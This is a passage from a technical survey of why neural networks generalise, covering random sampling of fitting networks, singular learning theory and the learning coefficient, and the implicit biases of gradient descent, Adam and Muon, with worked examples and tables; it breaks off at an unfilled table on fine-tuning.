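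If the activation satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x), as tanh does, or if there is no activation, the entries of the product behave like independent Gaussian numbers when the layers are very wide. The measured combinations of entries then carry no information about the unmeasured ones, so guess-and-check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent, however, provably does well in at least one such case, with two layers, no nonlinearity, suitable measurements and small starting weights.

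Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices, rescaled to a fixed size, is close to a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. If the true matrix also has rank one, guess-and-check recovers it almost perfectly in a deep enough model. This theorem assumes that the model is linear and that the target has the same rank-one structure that the random weights tend to produce.

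The width result differs from that of Mingard and colleagues, whose infinitely wide networks generalised well, because the two used different inputs. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so no two of these inputs overlap. Images of digits overlap a great deal, so fitting one changes the likely outputs for others even in an infinitely wide network.

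### The optimiser's share

The theorems about typical fitting networks don't rule out an optimiser finding better-than-typical ones, and direct experiments show that it often does. Its contribution looks larger or smaller depending on the baseline. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. With 600 examples, Pakman and colleagues' base network got 75.0% right when fitted at random and 88.5% when trained by full-batch gradient descent. Random fitting therefore accounts for about five sixths of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, but gradient descent removes more than half of the errors that random fitting leaves. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images, it removed more than three quarters of those errors.

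Optimiser settings also affect the error. When Mingard and colleagues trained their MNIST network with Adam and a different loss, the error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. They consider such differences secondary because both errors are far below the 50% expected from guessing, but the difference would matter to someone choosing between the two networks.

Nobody has compared randomly sampled networks that fit the training data with networks trained by gradient descent at the scale of a modern language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the chance that random weights would behave much like one trained language model, a Pythia model with 31 million weights. This estimate measures the volume of parameter space around a single solution, so it doesn't show how well other networks that fit the data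 would generalise.

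## Singular learning theory: when many parameter settings compute the same function

Singular learning theory studies how fast the volume of parameter space around a trained network shrinks as the neighbouring settings are required to fit the data more closely. Sumio Watanabe, who set out the theory in a 2009 monograph, showed that this rate determines which solutions a Bayesian learner favours when data are plentiful, and how well it predicts. A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior over the weights instead of settling on one setting.

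### Half a log n for every parameter

Classical large-sample statistics assumes that a model is regular. In a regular model, only one parameter setting computes each function, and the expected loss rises quadratically in every direction around the best setting.

At a distance r from the bottom of the bowl, the loss per example is higher by about r², so n examples rule out a setting only if nr² is well above 1. The remaining settings fill a ball with a radius of about 1/√n. With d parameters, the volume of that ball is proportional to n^(−d/2), and its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n plus a constant. Each parameter therefore adds a penalty of ½ log n, or about 4.6 with 10,000 examples, and is worth including only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than that. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, uses this penalty.

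Neural networks violate both assumptions because some of their weights can be unused. As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves its incoming weights free. The best settings then form lines or surfaces along which the loss is flat, and the model is singular. (Swapping two hidden units usually produces a separate copy of the solution, not a free direction.)

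### How the near-optimal volume shrinks

Levine compares two simple losses, w² and a²b². The first is a parabola in one parameter. The second arises when a model computes abx and the correct output is always 0. The model is right whenever a or b is zero, so the loss is lowest along the two axes of the (a, b) plane, which cross at the origin.

If every parameter ranges from −1 to 1, we can calculate the share of settings whose loss is at most ε. The last column adds a regular model with two parameters:

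| ε | w² | a²b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the share of near-optimal settings falls by a factor of 10 for w², 100 for a² + b², and only 6 or 7 for a²b². The share for a²b² is even larger than for the one-parameter model, despite the second parameter.

For small ε, the volume in general behaves like

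V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The losses w² and a²b² both have λ = ½, but m is 1 for w² and 2 for a²b². A model with d parameters has λ = d/2 if it is regular and λ ≤ d/2 if it is singular. A flatter minimum also lowers λ, so a loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss.

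### From volume to prediction error

After n examples, the settings that survive are roughly those with an excess loss below 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n − (m−1) log log n. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise:

F = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole dataset, averaged over its prior. S is the true distribution's average loss on the same examples. In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the classical penalty of (d/2) log n.

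The same coefficient governs generalisation. If the learner averages its predictions over the posterior, their expected divergence from the truth after n examples is about λ/n, so extra weights increase it only to the extent that they raise λ. With 10,000 examples, the expected divergence is about 0.05 nats for a regular model with 1,000 parameters (λ = 500) and 0.005 nats for a singular model of the same size with λ = 50.

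The theorem requires that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly, and that the loss is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. It also requires a limit on how much the log-likelihood varies near the best settings.

### Why the favoured solution changes with more data

The expansion also applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which has its own local learning coefficient λ. If the solution has an excess loss of ΔL per example, the expansion for its neighbourhood is nΔL + λ log n, ignoring smaller terms. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows only with log n.

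Suppose solution A is simple but inaccurate, with λ = 2 and an excess loss of 0.1 nats per example. Solution B has λ = 12 and no excess loss.

| Examples | Cost of A | Cost of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 55.3 | A |
| 600 | 72.8 | 76.8 | A |
| 700 | 83.1 | 78.6 | B |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 91.2 | B |

The posterior odds are e raised to the difference in cost. They are about 53 to 1 in favour of A at 600 examples and about 89 to 1 in favour of B at 700, so the posterior switches abruptly. The costs are equal when n/log n = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss), which is 100 here and gives n ≈ 647. A different prior could delay the switch or remove it, because this calculation leaves out terms that are not always small.

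*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that a regular model's posterior narrows steadily around one solution, whereas a singular model's posterior can jump between qualitatively different ones. If two solutions fit equally well, λ alone determines which one the posterior favours, and the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ grow as a power of n.

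### Estimating the local coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for small models with a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. For larger networks, researchers use an estimator due to Lau and colleagues, which samples weights near the trained solution w*:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the sampled weights − loss at w*)

The factor β, usually 1/log n, weakens the influence of the data so that the samples spread out. The procedure has three steps:

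1. Start at w* and take a small gradient step on a random batch of examples, with a weak pull back towards w*.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, and repeat many times.
3. Average the losses along the way, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

For the loss w², the samples follow a density proportional to e^(−nβw²), so w² averages 1/(2nβ) and the formula gives the correct estimate, ½. A direction along which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼ to the estimate, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. The estimate therefore depends on how the loss rises in every direction, whereas sharpness, covered in a later section, measures only the steepest.

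The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Researchers often run the estimator in the middle of training, when the weights may be at a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The sampler still returns a number there, but it is unclear what that number means.

### Stages in transformers and in a maze

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimated local learning coefficient while training small transformers, some on text and others on linear regression problems given in the prompt. They found that training went through stages, with transitions at which the estimate rose. Chen and colleagues (2023) had reported similar transitions in small autoencoders.

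In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable expected reward, replaces the loss. They proved a version of the free-energy formula for environments in which no episode can earn more than the optimum for its starting position, and tested the prediction that λ rises as regret falls.

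Their agent was a convolutional network controlling a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. It earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrank by 2% with every extra step in the main experiment. In 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere. Training passed through three phases, and Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in each phase for 25 independently trained networks:

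| Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimate jumped. During the last phase, the estimate drifted down, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. One would expect this if training moves towards more degenerate settings once regret can't fall much further.

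Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of cheese placement and reward decay, and chose this one because it produced two transitions most often. In two of the twelve, no network went through the middle phase. The test was also qualitative. Almost any sensible measure of complexity would rise as an agent learns to respond to the position of the cheese, so the staircase is better evidence that λ measures complexity than that a Bayesian trade-off drives training.

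Wang and Murfet tried to change what a network learns by changing λ. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets on data that two rules classify perfectly: checking that the brackets nest properly, and checking only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second check but fails the first. They calculated how each training example affects the λ of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise λ for one of them. This changed the share of networks that learned each rule. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but reweighting also changes the gradients directly, so the effect may not have come through λ.

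Learning in stages also means that a training example can help at one time and harm at another. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small network learning the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" lowered the loss on "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but raised it later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds.

### Does a low coefficient mean a sensible function?

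Even a perfect account of which solutions have low λ would leave open whether those solutions are good guesses about the world. Skalse (2023), in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, presses this point with a model of 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse concludes that, given the single data point (1, 1), this learner favours the complicated function x⁴ over the constant function 1, which seems the most natural answer. The reason is that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient. It only requires the four products in the other terms to be zero, and there are many ways to make a long product zero, whereas the constant function requires the longest product to equal 1, which leaves less freedom.

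The example needs a small correction, because with enough data to identify the polynomial, λ is 5/2 for both functions and only the multiplicity differs (11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant). x⁴ still has an advantage, but it grows very slowly with n. The simpler model ax + b³ illustrates Skalse's point with a difference in λ itself, which is 2/3 if the true function is x and 1 if it is the constant 1. So whether a function with low λ is simple in the ordinary sense depends on how the parameters map to functions.

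Skalse calls the theorem about generalisation a "Bayesian sleight of hand". The theorem guarantees good predictions relative to the prior built into the learner, which is useful only if that prior suits the problems people face. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to explanations based on simplicity in general.

A commenter on *My criticism of singular learning theory* concedes most of this, saying that the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all but does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse agrees that this states the criticism exactly. Both also expect low λ to go with simplicity in real networks, and the commenter maintains that the theory has made progress by reducing the remaining question to why natural datasets give networks a low λ.

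Another participant offers a partial answer. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four, the spare unit lets some parameters vary without changing the function, so λ is lower than it would be if the data needed all four. Networks would then learn simple data more easily, if small networks are a good model of how the world produces data. Buzaglo and colleagues' analysis of random fitting depends on a similar assumption.

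Levine adds that the theory does not guarantee that the solution with the lowest λ implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

### How many examples is enough?

Watanabe's formula is exact only in the limit where the number of training examples goes to infinity and the model stays fixed, but large networks have enormous numbers of weights. Skalse considers this limit uninteresting because classical theory already explains generalisation with unlimited data.

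Convergence to the limit can also be slow. For a²b², most of the near-optimal volume eventually lies close to the origin, where the axes cross. The central square with a and b both between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 1% of the whole area, holds 42% of the near-optimal volume at ε = 10⁻⁶ and still only 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². Skalse points out that the crossing never dominates with the loss min(|a|, |b|), which has the same minima but is not analytic. The central square keeps about 10% of the near-optimal volume for this loss, however small ε becomes. ReLU networks are not analytic either, although networks with smooth activations can approximate them.

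*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that exact singularities are also fragile. If the true loss is a²b² + 10⁻⁶(a² + b²), λ is 1, as in a regular model, but the second term has little effect until n is around a million. With fewer examples, the volume of low-loss parameters behaves as if λ were ½, its value without that term. An estimate of λ made at realistic n may therefore describe the landscape at one scale and differ from the coefficient in the theorem.

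The essay's main example is writing a matrix as a product of two others. The theory gives a low λ if some of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent components, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, the i-th singular value falls off roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5), with no clear gap between the large values and the negligible ones. For matrices like these, even the growth rate that the formula gives for the free energy is wrong. The essay still treats the measurements as useful, but recommends interpreting them as general quantities from statistical physics, which are meaningful without a singularity.

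Elliott and colleagues treat the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question, and note that Chen and colleagues confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models. That is a reasonable defence of using the formula to make predictions, but it does not extend to large networks until someone tests the formula there.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Skalse does not object to modelling training as Bayesian, citing evidence that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling. The experiments in the previous section suggest the two are less similar than this, since gradient descent often found better-than-typical solutions. A commenter on Skalse's post also thinks the difference between gradient descent and random sampling matters more than people realise, because networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise their training data even though a general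 solution exists.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) narrow the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions of the loss affect how easily the weights can move. They find that, for reasonable settings, if the distribution over weights near a solution settles, it settles into a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions are accessible.

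Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what noise does after the loss has reached zero. Take the loss a²b² again, with weights that follow the gradient, scaled up by a large factor β, plus random noise. Start on the a-axis, where b = 0:

1. Noise keeps knocking b away from zero, and the gradient pushes it back. On average, βa²b² settles at ½.
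2. The gradient also has a part along the axis, which moves a at the rate −2βab². Substituting the average from step 1 gives −1/a.
3. The weights therefore drift towards the origin, faster as they get closer, and in the limit of large β they stay there.

Every point on the axis has zero loss, so gradient descent without noise would not move. With noise, the weights drift to the most singular point. Larsson's analysis suggests that for any real-analytic loss, the weights similarly move through more and more singular parts of the set of minima, limited to those they can reach without leaving the set.

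Larsson derives this as a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the actual process converges to it. The derivation requires noise that is equally strong in every direction, which noise from random batches generally is not, and it excludes ReLU networks. It also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks, whereas Watanabe's theorem concerns the expected loss as the dataset grows. Larsson leaves a rigorous connection between the two as an open problem.

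## Which solution gradient descent, Adam and Muon converge to

Gradient descent is biased towards some exact fits to the training data over others, even without noise or a penalty on the weights. We can calculate which fit it reaches for linear models, but theorists have only partial answers for deeper networks, and those answers depend on the optimiser.

### The smallest exact fit in linear regression

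Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 10. All weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 fit it exactly. The gradient of the squared loss is the prediction error times x, so every gradient descent step is a multiple of (1, 2). If the weights start at zero, they can therefore only reach the line at (2, 4).

The weights (2, 4) are the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every other exact fit has the form (2 + 2c, 4 − c) with c ≠ 0, and its squared norm is 20 + 5c².

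The argument works for any number of examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of those inputs. Any two exact fits make the same prediction on every training input, so the difference between them is perpendicular to all the inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding such a difference to the solution that gradient descent finds can only make it longer. (From any other starting point, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to that point.)

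Sign descent reaches a different fit. It uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so it changes every weight by the same amount. In the example, it raises both weights equally and stops at (3.33, 3.33). This fit has a larger Euclidean norm than (2, 4), at 4.71 against 4.47, but its largest weight is smaller. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that with one training example and suitably shrinking steps, sign descent reaches the fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any weight).

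### The maximum margin in classification

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. If some weights classify every training example correctly, scaling them up always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted classes.

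Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that for a linear classifier, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin. When m is large, an example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with m = 10 counts about 148 times as much as one with m = 15. Later growth in the weights therefore comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary, and the weights approach a weighted sum of those examples, which is the form of the maximum-margin solution.

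Convergence is extremely slow. Take two examples with label +1 and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that m is w₁ for one and 2w₂ for the other. The smallest weights that make both values at least 1 are (1, ½), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5. With the loss e^(−m), which the logistic loss resembles when m is large, and very small steps from zero, the solution is w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t):

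| Training time t | Total loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000012 | 0.53 |

The error in the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so ordinary training may stop long before the weights' direction is close to its limit. In general, the weights after t steps are ŵ log t plus an error of order at most log log t, where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin m of at least 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu use this expansion to study other optimisers in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026).

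### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

A ReLU network with L layers and no added constants is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Training can again lower the loss forever by scaling up the weights, so the direction is what matters. Finding the direction with the largest margin is equivalent to this problem:

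minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; w) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that once gradient descent classifies the training data well enough, any direction the weights approach is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the weights of a broad class of homogeneous networks do converge to a single direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) builds on both results.

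A KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) meets all the constraints and satisfies

w = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; w),

where no λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero unless example i has yᵢf(xᵢ; w) = 1 exactly. To first order, no small change in the weights reduces their norm without breaking a constraint. The equation also writes the weights in terms of the training examples, and Haim and colleagues used it in 2022 to reconstruct training data from trained networks.

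Every KKT point of a linear classifier has the largest possible margin, but a KKT point of a deeper network may be only locally optimal, or not even locally optimal. Suppose a model has two squared ReLU units, f = max(w₁, 0)² + 2 max(w₂, 0)², and is trained on one example with label +1. The directions (0, 1) and (1, 0) both satisfy the KKT conditions, but with weights of length 1, the first gives a margin of 2 and the second a margin of only 1.

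If both weights start positive, w₂ grows faster and the direction converges to (0, 1). But if w₂ starts negative, its unit outputs zero and receives no gradient, so w₂ never changes. Then w₁ grows without bound and the direction converges to (1, 0), which has half the best possible margin.

### The preference for low rank

Another preference is for low-rank matrices, which are built from few independent components. It is tested mainly in matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to recover a partly observed matrix. If the weight matrices are large enough, their product can equal any matrix, but gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find one of low rank.

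To see why, suppose a single component has correct strength s and the model represents it as a product p = uv, with u and v starting equal. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss, p changes at the rate 2p(s − p). While p is near zero, this rate is about 2sp, so p stays small for a long time and then rises quickly, and components with larger s rise first.

If components of strength 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, then at time 2 the stronger one has reached 4.00 and the weaker one only 0.05, so the matrix is almost rank one. A model with a single weight per component would have learned 86% of each by then.

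*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how gradient descent learns the components in two-layer linear networks from strongest to weakest, with a delay proportional to 1/s before it learns a component of strength s. If a few strong components are enough to fit the observed entries, training can finish before the weaker ones have grown.

### A case where every norm goes to infinity

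It is tempting to describe this preference as minimising some norm, such as the sum of the singular values (the strengths of the components), because a small sum often goes with low rank. Razin and Cohen showed in 2020 that no norm can account for it in general. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with the top-left entry missing:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

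The Euclidean norm and the sum of the singular values are both smallest at x = 0. Every exact fit has determinant −1. But if the layers start out suitably balanced, gradient descent with very small steps never changes the sign of the determinant, because a singular value shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

When the determinant starts positive, the loss can approach zero only if the bottom-right entry is a tiny number e instead of 0 and x is larger than about 1/e, which keeps the determinant ex − 1 positive. As the loss falls, x and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, and the matrix gets closer to rank one. For example, the exact fit with x = 10 has singular values of about 10.1 and 0.1.

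In this example, a preference for low rank predicts the outcome, while norm minimisation predicts the opposite. The result depends on the sign of the initial determinant, but one counterexample is enough to rule out norm minimisation as the general explanation.

### A single ReLU unit with no regulariser

Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that, for a single ReLU unit with the squared loss, no other function of the weights can replace the norm in describing which solution gradient descent reaches. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, note that the counterexample needs only three training examples with three features each. They explain that a ReLU unit gets no gradient from examples on which it outputs zero, so the solution depends on which examples activated the unit during training. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a small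 slope for negative inputs, does reach the exact fit with the smallest norm.

The ReLU unit's weights end up at most twice as far from their starting point as the nearest exact fit is. Lai and colleagues found a much closer match for one or two ReLU units trained on random inputs with very many dimensions. Such inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, so fitting one example hardly affects the others. For n examples with d independent features of variance 1, the weights' distance from the smallest suitable fit is of order √(n/d).

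With 100 examples and a million features, that distance is about 0.01, up to a constant factor. However, the theorem requires d to be much larger than n². CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, since each image has only 3,072 numbers, which is less than the number of training images.

### Adam, Muon and their norms

Adam and Muon, which many developers use to train large models, step in a different direction from gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, as in sign descent.

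Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. It averages recent gradients into a matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and steps along UVᵀ. This procedure, called orthogonalisation, sets every non-zero singular value to 1.

Each idealised method takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given size of step, but the methods measure size differently:

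| Method | Measure of size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm (for a matrix, also called the Frobenius norm) |
| Sign descent, as a stand-in for Adam | ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute weight |
| Muon with exact orthogonalisation | spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 |

Gronich and Vardi proved that these norms also determine the margins for smooth homogeneous networks. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit is a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem with the matching norm, which for Muon is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The result requires the step size to shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the degree of homogeneity, usually the depth.

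The prediction was tested on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU units, which the theorem covers only with a further assumption.

These theorems assume gradients computed on the whole training set, and they can fail with small batches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two inputs from different classes, (1, −ε) and (ε, −1), for a small positive ε. The inputs have the same sign in each coordinate, so sign descent on one example at a time always assigns them to the same class, although a linear classifier can separate them. Enough momentum restores an approximate version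 of the margin result.

### How practical Muon loses its spectral margin

Exact orthogonalisation takes a lot of compute, so the usual version of Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ five times to each singular value s.

Wu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, with a small enough constant step size, this version converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent:

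1. As training continues, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so G/(‖G‖ + ε) is close to G/ε.
2. For such small inputs, only the polynomial's linear term matters. Five rounds multiply each singular value by 3.4445⁵, or about 485.
3. The update is therefore nearly proportional to G. The remaining differences have a finite total, so the weights stay within a fixed distance of a gradient descent path while both grow without limit.

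The simplest example has one training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ratio of the two learned diagonal weights should approach 2 if training maximises the Frobenius margin and 1 if it maximises the spectral margin. With ε above zero, the ratio moved towards 2. With ε removed, five rounds of the polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so training maximises neither margin.

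Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of rounds during training. With a simpler polynomial, their schedule uses 69 rounds by step one million.

This result probably matters little for training large language models. With the default ε, the update becomes nearly linear only when the gradient norm falls below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is unlikely in language-model pre-training because the loss stays far above zero. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens late in large-scale training.

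### Adam's dependence on the step-size schedule

For Adam, the margin result can fail even without a stabilising constant. In *Watch Your Step*, a later paper, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied step sizes proportional to t^α and found three regimes. The boundaries depend on the depth L:

| Depth | ℓ∞ margin if steps shrink faster than | No single regulariser if steps shrink more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
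| 2 | t^(−0.5) | a constant (so the steps would have to grow) |
| 3 | t^(−0.67) | t^(−0.17) |
| 10 | t^(−0.9) | t^(−0.4) |

Between the two boundaries, they proved an ℓ∞ result only under the assumption that the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero entries. A constant step size falls in the last column for any depth above two.

In Adam's average of squared gradients, the contribution of old values decays at a fixed rate. If the steps stay large, the squared gradients shrink faster than the contribution of the earlier, larger ones decays. The average then decays at the same rate for every weight, so the ratios between its entries stay at values fixed earlier in training. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, fixed scale for each weight.

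With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the loss in this regime falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, almost regardless of the schedule. Adam still favours a large margin, but the margin is measured in a weighted Euclidean norm whose weights depend on the run.

Gronich and Vardi proved that no single regulariser describes all runs, using a linear network with one unit per layer and datasets of two examples. By changing only the initial weights, they could make the limiting solution any point on a surface where the output for one example is exactly 1. A regulariser that explained all these limits would have to be constant along the surface. They combined many datasets to show that it must be constant everywhere, so it cannot favour any solution.

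For linear networks of any width, they proved this only for convex regularisers, which include all squared norms. A non-convex regulariser could still exist for wider networks, but it would have to be constant on networks with one unit per layer.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST digits. The fastest-decaying schedule, t^(−0.7), gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, and constant or slowly decaying steps gave the smallest. Adam normally includes a constant of 10⁻⁸ in its denominator, which should eventually push it towards the Euclidean margin. Including this constant made little difference to the margins for most of training and did not change their order at the end.

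### Can the norm change test accuracy?

Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, proved that a difference in margin can change predictions on new data. In their model, each class is a round Gaussian cloud around a random mean, and the number of classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They compared Adam and exact Muon with row normalisation, which rescales the gradient separately for each output unit.

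Row normalisation produces weights that point along each class mean, which is the best direction in this setting. Adam's weights follow the signs of the mean's entries, and the resulting vector points about 37 degrees away from the mean on average. Muon evens out the singular values of the matrix of class means, which also changes the directions of the weights. All three methods fit the training data, but row normalisation therefore has the highest test accuracy in high dimensions.

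Adam can outperform row normalisation when the data line up with the coordinate axes. If feature j has mean μⱼ and independent noise of variance σⱼ², its best weight is proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ². When the features with the largest means are also the noisiest, row normalisation gives them too much weight, and Adam partly corrects this by making the weights more equal. Kim and colleagues found that row normalisation regained its advantage when they applied the same random rotation to the means and the noise. Adam's relative performance can therefore depend on the choice of axes, even when the classes are equally easy to separate.

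### Muon and the loss of simplicity bias

Muon also changes which solution a network reaches within a limited training time. In the earlier example with components of strength 4 and 1, an idealised Muon increases both factors of each component at the same constant speed. Both components start near zero and reach 1 at time 1, which completes the weaker one. The stronger one reaches 4 at time 2. Muon is fast because it learns the components at the same time rather than one after another, but it loses gradient descent's simplicity bias, which in this example is a preference for few components.

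Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks where this loss does harm. In one, a linear network mapped seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output through a shared hidden layer. The same simple rule applied to all 49 input-output pairings, but the network trained on 14 of them. SGD learned the rule for all 49, with a hidden layer of approximate rank 4. The idealised Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on most of the others.

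They found the same difference in a small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2 when trained with SGD, but poorly when trained with Muon.

Learning every component at once can also help when some classes or groups are rare. Rare classes correspond to weak components, which gradient descent learns late. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) used image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than normalised gradient descent or sign descent, both with momentum, especially early in training. In a small language model, Muon learned rare tokens faster than SGD and Adam.

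Muon's advantage in the linear theory is temporary, because gradient descent and the idealised Muon eventually reach the same solution. Muon also did not consistently outperform Adam. Adam did slightly better on the rarest groups in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and about as well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, after longer fine-tuning.

An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues helps to reconcile the two sets of results. They added a pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, so it was more accurate on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, SGD learned it first, so Muon did better. Muon therefore tends to help when the useful pattern is weak and to hurt when it is strong.

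The experiments that favour SGD are all small, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models reliably with SGD. For such models, the practical choice is usually between Muon and Adam, and the differences between those two are less clear.

### Fine-tuning with a different optimiser

Qu and colleagues tested whether the optimiser used to train a model affects which optimiser works best for fine-tuning it. They trained two language models with 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to them.

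| Fine-tuning method | Pre-trained with Muon | Pre-trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
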